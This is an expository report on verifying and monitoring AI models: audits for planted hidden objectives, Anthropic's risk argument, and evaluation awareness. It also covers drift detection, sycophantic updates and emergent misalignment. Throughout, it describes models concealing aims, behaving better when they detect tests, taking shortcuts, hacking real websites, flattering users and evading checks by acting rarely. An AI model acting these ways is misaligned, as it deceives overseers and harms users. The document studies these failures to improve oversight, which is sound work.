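Some claims about dispositions are still rate claims. A developer can write 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and count the refusals, and the result holds for similar requests. For a capable model, however, "fit for purpose" also includes the much stronger claim that the model does not pursue hidden aims in any context. This is a universal claim because it covers every context, and a mechanism claim because an aim is part of how the model arrives at its output. Good answers are weaker evidence for this claim than usual, since a model with a hidden aim might have a reason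 to give them.

### Looking for an aim that somebody planted

Researchers can test whether auditors can detect a hidden aim by planting one in a model, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The researchers wrote documents about 52 fictional quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a collection of separate habits.

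Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing that it had a worrying objective but not what it was. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them it needed. The data were unusually helpful because they included documents that described the quirks outright.

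An outside auditor will rarely get the training data, so a method that works from activations alone would be valuable. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose one that compares a new model with models that researchers have already studied:

1. Train a dictionary of 65,536 features on the activations of four reference models, and work out once what the features mean.
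2. Run the reference models and the new model on the same text. Fit a linear map *D* that predicts the new model's activations *h* from the dictionary's readings *z*.
3. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual r = h − Dz.
4. Train a sparse autoencoder on *r*, to find features of the new model that the dictionary does not cover.

Wu and Che trained small add-ons to the parameters of two models, Mistral and Qwen, to plant one of three objectives: promoting a fictional brand of dessert, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, or advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The residual method ranked the planted mechanism first among its features in all six runs that tested this (three random seeds for each model). Intervening on the residual features reduced the rate of the planted behaviour to zero for all six combinations of objective and model. On Mistral, they also tested two existing methods,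 a sparse autoencoder trained on the new model alone and a *crosscoder*, which learns one dictionary for a pair of models, but neither ranked the planted mechanism first.

Six successes out of six is a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, a method that succeeded only 61 percent of the time would produce such a record about one time in 20. The residual is also large. The dictionary failed to account for 59 percent of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73 percent in Qwen's, so an auditor has to search through a lot of ordinary activity to find the anomaly. Finally, the method is designed to find what is unusual about a model. If all the reference models had the same undesirable aim, perhaps because their developers had trained them in similar ways, the dictionary would account for it, and it would not appear in the residual.

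### From planted aims to unplanted ones

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability π that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit would find such an aim with probability *d*. If the audit finds nothing, and it never raises false alarms, the probability of a hidden aim falls to

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + 1 − π].

With π at 10 percent and *d* at 75 percent, the result is 2.7 percent. With *d* at 25 percent, it is 7.7 percent, so the audit has barely lowered the auditor's estimate. Experiments with planted aims estimate *d* for planted aims, and it is unclear how well that estimate applies to aims that were not planted.

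*d* is probably lower for unplanted aims. The teams in the 2025 exercise knew there was something to find, so they would not have stopped at the first innocent explanation. The researchers had also chosen an objective they could state in a sentence, which made it clear when a team had succeeded. An aim that arose by accident over the whole of training might be impossible to state so neatly, and no document in the training data would describe it. However, the researchers had trained their model to conceal its aim, and a model with an accidental aim might not be good at concealing it. So *d* could be higher for some unplanted aims, but nobody knows how common those are.

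Wu and Che give an example of the difference. In the ordinary Qwen model, with nothing planted, the residual method found a group of features related to emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Changing the activity of these features changed how the model framed political questions but did not change the results on 100 unrelated control prompts. This is a real discovery about the model's mechanisms, but Wu and Che had no answer key to check it against. They describe it only as a difference between Qwen and the four reference models on the prompts they used, and they cannot say what else a complete audit would have found.

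Planted aims are therefore most useful for rejecting bad methods. If an audit misses a planted aim involving a dessert brand, there is little reason to trust it to find anything subtler. Including some models with no planted aim would also help, because a team that reports a hidden objective in every model would score perfectly on the planted cases.

### How Anthropic tests a new model

Developers can't plant an aim in the model they intend to sell, so for that they have to combine many kinds of indirect evidence. They report the results in a *system card*, a document that accompanies the release of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which appeared in June, runs to more than 300 pages. (Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while only vetted partners can use Mythos.)

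About 120 of those pages concern alignment. The evidence includes reports from staff who used the model in a pilot, a review of the training data, outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, and tests for particular faults, such as lying about being an AI or passing on flawed results without comment. Anthropic also tested how well the model could evade its checks, for example by hiding a secret password or deliberately taking an action only very rarely. The ability to act so rarely matters because a model that could choose to misbehave once in 100,000 uses would pass almost any test suite of ordinary size.

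Much of the evidence comes from the *automated behavioural audit*. One language model simulates the users and computer systems around the new model and tries to draw out bad behaviour over a long exchange. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as misleading the user, helping with misuse, or taking drastic action that nobody asked for. Automation lets a developer test far more situations than people could write by hand. However, the audit covers only the situations that the first model generates, and the accuracy of the scores depends on the judge.

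On these tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 about as well behaved as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all of Anthropic's other earlier models. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. A test of behaviour alone could not have distinguished these actions from clumsy mistakes.

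Anthropic itself explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. This ranking is less useful to a deployer than it may seem, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still not be good enough, and both can share a fault that the evaluations do not cover.

Outside checks before release can also be narrow. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, but its agreement with Anthropic covered the model's ability to do AI research. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate such work. This finding does not establish how the model would use the abilities it has.

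### The argument that hidden misalignment is unlikely

Test results don't amount to a claim of safety until someone connects them in an argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to do this for Mythos 5 and for "Model 2", a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally. Its argument is more explicit than a system card's usually is, so its weaknesses are easier to see.

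Anthropic's risk report starts from a definition of misalignment that is close to a mechanism claim. It defines misalignment as a property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, as quoted in thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. This holds even if nobody can observe the computation. Misalignment is *pervasive* if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is *context-dependent* if it occurs only under conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly have missed them. It is *severe* if it could contribute to one of eight routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research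 or copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic then divides the expected harm into three parts, for known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment:

expected harm = Σ P_i · H_i · U_i.

P_i is the probability that misalignment of type *i* exists, H_i is the harm it would be expected to cause, and U_i is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition, and the only difficulty is estimating its terms. Anthropic acknowledges that its models have known faults but argues that the expected catastrophic harm from these faults is low. It gives four reasons for thinking that P_i is very low for unknown pervasive misalignment. These reasons depend on a separate claim about what the models could hide.

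| Claim | Evidence Anthropic offers | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight undetected | In tests they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising actions and at misbehaving selectively | A model with these abilities might conceal them in the tests |
| Experience with earlier models makes unknown pervasive misalignment unlikely | Anthropic trained those models in similar ways and saw nothing of the kind | Similar training can produce different behaviour, and earlier models might have hidden theirs |
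| Experience with deliberately misaligned models makes it somewhat unlikely | It took special training to produce them, and their misbehaviour was easy to see | Accidental misalignment may not resemble the deliberate kind |
| The training process makes it somewhat unlikely | Misbehaviour in use would probably have appeared in training first | People outside the company can hardly check this |
| The alignment assessment makes it unlikely | The tests gave misalignment many opportunities to show itself | The model may have recognised the tests |

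Two judgements of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" can combine to give "very unlikely", but only if the reasons for them do not all fail together. Suppose two checks each miss one misaligned model in five. If their misses are independent, both checks miss one misaligned model in 25, but if they miss the same models, the figure stays at one in five and the second check adds nothing. A model that was good at concealment would defeat both the tests of covert capabilities and the alignment assessment, and if earlier models had been good at it too, their clean record would be weak evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

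The argument from earlier models also conflicts somewhat with the evidence on underspecification. Copies of BERT that differed only in their random seeds could behave very differently, and successive Claude models differ in much more than a seed. Experience with one model is some evidence about the next, but it is stronger evidence for behaviour that training directly shapes than for behaviour that nobody measured.

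Even so, the conclusion about pervasive misalignment is fairly plausible. A model that schemed in a large share of its conversations would have to hide this from thousands of staff and many automated checks. thezvi objects to many of the individual arguments but also accepts that Anthropic would probably know if a model were pervasively misaligned.

The conclusion about context-dependent misalignment is much harder to accept. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, with less confidence, and relies on weaker versions of the same reasons. It adds that a model would have to get many steps right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough. But thezvi points out that the context could be the model's confidence that it is not in a test. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would count as context-dependent, although it might behave badly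 most of the time it is in use. The definition covers any misalignment that testers would miss, not just the kind with a rare trigger, such as a secret phrase, that the name suggests.

Anthropic lists four limits of its assessment. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. Evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. These are the right four concerns, and covert capabilities, evaluation awareness and context-dependent misalignment can each make a clean test result misleading.

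The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from very low in February to low in August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to thezvi, models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. This matters because much of Anthropic's argument about the risk relies on the claim that it would have noticed a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, keeps the rating of low and cites the August argument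 in support.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations* drew attention to it in 2025 and compared it to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to act differently when they know they are being observed. A few months later, Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found low rates of deception, but could not rule out that these were partly due to the model's awareness of the tests (Fortune, 2025).

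Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests as tests and never fails those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only about 300 then show how it behaves when it does not detect a test, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its failure rate in those cases rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, there is no bound at all, and more tests of the same kind do not help because the sample is biased.

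Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can miss some of its awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic found in June that this awareness in Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized", and has therefore built a pipeline that examines the model's internal states. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the internal states show no sign of awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a specific choice or action.

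According to its system card, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Taken at face value, these scores mean that awareness of the test influenced Mythos 5.2's behaviour in more than two fifths of the transcripts, which are the main behavioural evidence about the model.

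The figures do not show what that influence was. A model that notices a test might refuse a request it would otherwise have granted, or might just add a sentence to an answer it would have given anyway. The main criticism from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction, so nobody knows how much to discount the rest of the assessment. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic already has a way to measure the effect. Its June card covers experiments in which researchers inhibited Mythos 5's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

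Within two days of the release, peralice, who is outside the company, tried a cruder version and called the work very tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs. With an added line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, it did so in 7 percent. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it.

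This result comes from one task and one sentence, and in a real evaluation the model is not told so plainly that it is being tested. But if the result held more widely, a developer whose tests were obvious to the model would underestimate this kind of cheating about fivefold. Grading was also complicated, because some runs that first looked like false alarms turned out to be cases where the model had described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code.

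Making tests more realistic, the natural remedy, has had mixed results. When Anthropic's researchers made the scenarios in their automated audit tool more realistic, most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several seemed to improve, taking less drastic action on their own initiative, but the transcripts showed that some had not noticed the temptation because it was buried in mundane material. The researchers describe realism as an open challenge.

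A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make that evidence plainer, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions. Its stated belief that it was in a test was therefore a poor guide to what it would do without that belief.

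### How OpenAI measures the gap

OpenAI has taken a more direct approach to the same problem. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's tests and in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do, and matched the tests with production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction.

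All six models did worse in the tests than in production. This evidence suggests that the tests underestimated how well the models would perform in use, whereas most discussions of evaluation awareness would lead readers to expect the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. They then ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it the test's correct objective or an incorrect one changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions.

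This may help to explain the result for Fable 5.2. The line about a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour" revealed that there was a test and also hinted at what it was about. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by varying the line.

Other work suggests that the bias can go either way. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding it made such behaviour less common. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks that nothing real is at stake. The correction for evaluation awareness therefore depends on the model, the behaviour and what the model takes the test to be about, so a developer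 can't simply mark every result down by a fixed amount.

Anthropic's pipeline works before release and can detect awareness that the model never puts into words, but it does not yet show how much that awareness matters. OpenAI's comparison measures the difference in behaviour directly, but it needs records of real use. A new model has none, or only those from a limited pilot, so the developer has to assume that the difference will be similar to that in earlier models. Comparing average success rates would also miss a hidden aim that the model acted on very rarely.

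## Confirming that the deployed model still behaves as verified

Verification evidence applies to one set of parameters, running on particular machines and receiving particular kinds of input. All of these can change once the model is in use. An operator therefore has to keep checking whether the running model is still the verified one, whether its inputs still resemble the tested ones, and whether an update has changed anything its developers meant to keep the same.

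### Whether it is the same model

A hospital that holds the parameters of its pneumonia score can compute a cryptographic hash of the file and compare it with the hash recorded at verification. If even one parameter has changed, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. But a model with unchanged parameters can still give different answers, because its output also depends on the hardware, the software that runs it and the format in which the computer stores numbers.

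Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. If the two most likely next words have probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400, both round to 0.4004 in bf16 and tie, but in a 32-bit format the first word ranks higher. Ashmore and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for such problems called *on-target testing*, which means running the tests on the hardware the deployed system will use.

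On-target testing is harder when a company runs the same model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse for weeks, although nobody had changed the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of requests.
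- From 25 August, some misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that picks the next word. Some of its steps had been running in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could disagree about which word was likeliest and lose that word altogether. A workaround from December 2024 had contained the problem. The engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a fast method for finding the likeliest words.

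Anthropic's evaluations missed all three, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that grades only the final answer may not detect it. The evaluations were also too noisy. Suppose a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points, but a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points when accuracy is 80 percent. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points. Some users had much worse results than the average because a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

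### Testing a model that someone else runs

A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot hash its parameters, but can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. Let *P* be the distribution of the trusted copy's answers and *Q* that of the service's answers. Let m(P, Q) be the average number of positions at which an answer from *P* and an answer from *Q* to the same prompt have the same token. The test estimates

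m(P, P) + m(Q, Q) − 2m(P, Q).

The measured difference is zero if the trusted copy and the service have the same distribution of answers. Suppose each answer is "yes" or "no", and the copy answers "yes" 90 percent of the time and the service 60 percent. Two answers from the copy match 82 percent of the time, two from the service 52 percent, and one from each 58 percent. Adding the first two rates and subtracting twice the third gives 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To check whether chance could explain a difference this large, a computer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

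With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected a modified model 77 percent of the time. The modifications included compressing the parameters and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test was much worse at distinguishing a 16-bit version from a 32-bit one. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the parameters Meta had published. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would wrongly flag only one or two of 31 faithful services.

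In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) test whether a model has changed by sending it the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of further training, and running it every hour costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They also asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed or described one.

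To avoid false alarms, they compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This slows detection, because a change takes a day to have its full effect on the comparison. The method would also probably have missed Anthropic's routing error at first, when it affected 0.8 percent of requests, because only about 18 percent of 24-request samples would have contained an affected request. Fewer than a quarter of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace return the probabilities that the method needs.

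A product can also get worse while the model and its servers stay the same. In the spring of 2026, users complained for six weeks about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Willison (2026) highlights one that was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes reached different groups of users at different times, so the symptoms varied widely. A statistical test of the model alone would not have detected these faults, so an operator also has to test the complete product.

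### Whether the inputs are still the same

Ashmore and colleagues give four sources of distribution shift. Each could affect the pneumonia score:

- *The data did not represent the operating domain*, or people started using the model more widely than its designers intended. A hospital might begin to use a score built for adults on teenagers.
- *A component that supplies the inputs fails.* A batch of thermometers might read too high.
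- *An adversary alters the inputs.* Someone might enter false values to get a patient admitted.
- *The underlying process changes.* A new treatment might alter which patients survive. Ashmore and colleagues consider such changes especially pernicious when they arise because people are reacting to the model.

A simple way to detect a shift is the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small deviations that would not stand out on any single day. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which today's average differs from its usual value. Each day, the chart updates a running total:

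S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + z − 0.5).

Subtracting 0.5 stops ordinary variation from building up in *S*, and an alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold, here 4. Suppose 25 pneumonia patients arrive each day, and their daily average temperature has a mean of 38.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The hospital then buys thermometers that read 0.2 °C too high.

| Day | Average temperature (°C) | *z* | *S* |
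|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 38.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 38.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 38.3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 38.2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, after 200 patients have received scores based on wrong temperatures. No single day's average would have been convincing, because even with accurate thermometers it would reach 38.4 about one day in 44.

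If the daily averages follow a normal distribution, this chart takes about 8 days on average to detect a shift of this size and raises a false alarm about once every 340 days. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 increases the delay to about 10 days and reduces false alarms to about one every 940 days. But the score has 46 inputs, and each could drift up or down, so the hospital would need 92 charts. At a threshold of 4, these would together raise a false alarm about every four days. Reducing this to one a year would require a threshold of about 8.6, which would increase the delay to about 17 days, or more than 400 patients.

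These charts track only the average of each input, which could stay the same even if the hospital started to receive different combinations of the same ages and illnesses. Ashmore and colleagues note that most detection methods need many inputs before they can raise an alarm. One alternative, which works for a single patient, is to draw boxes around the training data and flag any new case that falls outside them. However, a box that only spans the range of each input would include a pregnant 90-year-old. Ashmore and colleagues list timely detection as an open challenge, especially for inputs with many dimensions, such as images.

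An operator can also miss a change because the inputs have not shifted. If the hospital stopped sending asthmatic patients to intensive care, their records on arrival would look the same, but more of them would die. The operator could tell that the score had become wrong only by checking outcomes.

### What outcomes revealed about a sepsis model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows why a local check against outcomes is necessary and why the result can be hard to interpret. Its developer, Epic, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18 percent of hospitalised patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis.

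The two evaluations measured different things, so distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well on Epic's definition partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Monitoring the inputs would not have exposed this, because the fault was in the definition of a correct answer.

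Later evaluations give better evidence that the setting matters too. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies of more than 900,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with very little of the variation between results due to chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results have ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

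Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients for their 2026 evaluation. The second version did better at all four health systems, and its AUROC was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

Evaluating a model while it is in use can make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient is more likely to count as septic and the alert as correct. The researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the launch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. Running both versions without showing anyone the alerts would have avoided this problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

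### Whether an update changes something else

Developers also change models on purpose. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

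OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that the update had passed. The update's scores on OpenAI's test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released it. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged flattery, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

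The trial with users was a particularly poor check for this fault because people often like being flattered. One of the changes had also rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, so training and the trial were biased in the same direction. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a problem caused by the combination. OpenAI now treats problems with a model's general behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

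*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, can have a more extreme side effect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. It did so about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. The lower figure better indicates how widespread the effect was.

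Other researchers have found the same effect after different kinds of training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on the car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, from October 2026, reports rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medicine, finance and sports.

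The effect does not occur in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in all four model families it tested, but its two open models also had more than 200 billion parameters. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues cite work in which other training data made a 14-billion-parameter model misaligned 40 percent of the time.

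Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models had learned, on average, 93 percent of the coding task before the wider misalignment appeared, so a developer could often avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. To do so, the developer needs a test that reveals when misalignment begins.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that the usual tests may not do this. They fine-tuned two models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and asked the standard questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python code. With 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the rates of misaligned answers were:

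| Model | Standard questions | With the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4 percent | 22.3 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1 percent | 31.2 percent |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the update was nearly harmless. Standard tests can also miss faults that remain after a repair. Wang and colleagues reduced a misaligned model's misalignment rate to 0.1 percent with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation, and the repaired models could pass the standard test but still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. Secure code may be the better remedy because it covers the context in which the fault arose, but a developer can't choose a remedy that way without knowing what caused the fault.

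### Comparing two versions

A developer can look for unexpected changes by comparing the new version with the old one, most simply by running both on the same inputs and examining the cases where they disagree. Two versions of the pneumonia score could each be right for 90 percent of patients and still disagree on 20 percent, if their mistakes were on entirely different patients. The comparison doesn't require the right answers, so the hospital can use recent patients whose outcomes are still unknown. Doctors can then concentrate on the patients for whom the two versions disagree.

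For a language model, almost every answer will differ in wording, so researchers also compare the versions' internal features. Wang and colleagues call this *model diffing*, and their version has four steps:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same prompts, and use a sparse autoencoder to measure the activity of 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity has increased.
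3. Strengthen each of the top 1,000 features in the old version and see whether the bad behaviour appears. For those with the strongest effect, weaken the feature in the new version and see whether the behaviour goes away.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most, to work out what they represent.

The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Its activity alone separated every misaligned model they compared from every aligned one.

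This feature also gave an early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad and the misalignment tests still gave a score of zero. It may have detected a real change that the tests missed, since Dubiński and colleagues found that 5 percent insecure code was enough to cause misaligned answers when they asked for Python formatting. The experiments used different data, so the agreement is only suggestive.

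Some differences between versions will be harmless effects of the new subject matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good examples from the same field, so that these effects cancel out.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew the bad behaviour and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. When they ranked features using only the training data, without those prompts, the toxic persona feature was still in the top 100, but someone had to recognise it as a problem. An update like OpenAI's changes many things at once, so a reviewer could easily mistake a flattery feature for an intended improvement in warmth.

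### What a built-in test could check

Aircraft and other machines often include a *built-in test*, which checks the equipment while it is in service. Ashmore and colleagues say that the usual software versions need to be supplemented with tests designed for learned models. Several are feasible already:

| Check | Reference | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the parameters | The hash of the verified file | Faults in the hardware or the surrounding software |
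| Rerun a fixed set of cases | Outputs recorded at verification | Changes that affect only other inputs, or only some requests |
| Monitor activations | The range of each activation during verification | Errors that stay within the range |
| Change a live input slightly and rerun the model | A stated requirement, such as a score that never falls as breathing rate rises | Errors that do not violate the requirement |

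Monitoring activations can catch a *single event upset*, in which something such as radiation flips a bit in a chip's memory. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns a parameter of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would push activations far outside their normal range. Flipping the least significant bit changes the same parameter by only 0.00000006. The monitor would miss this change, but it would hardly ever matter.

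All these references are partial. An operator could get a fuller one by keeping a copy of the verified model and running it on every input the deployed model receives. Comparing their outputs would show whether the two still compute the same function, but both may be wrong even when they agree, particularly on inputs unlike any in the verification data. After an update, many differences are also intentional. If OpenAI had compared every answer from the two versions of GPT-4o, it would have found a vast number of changes in tone, but the comparison would not have shown which ones were faults.

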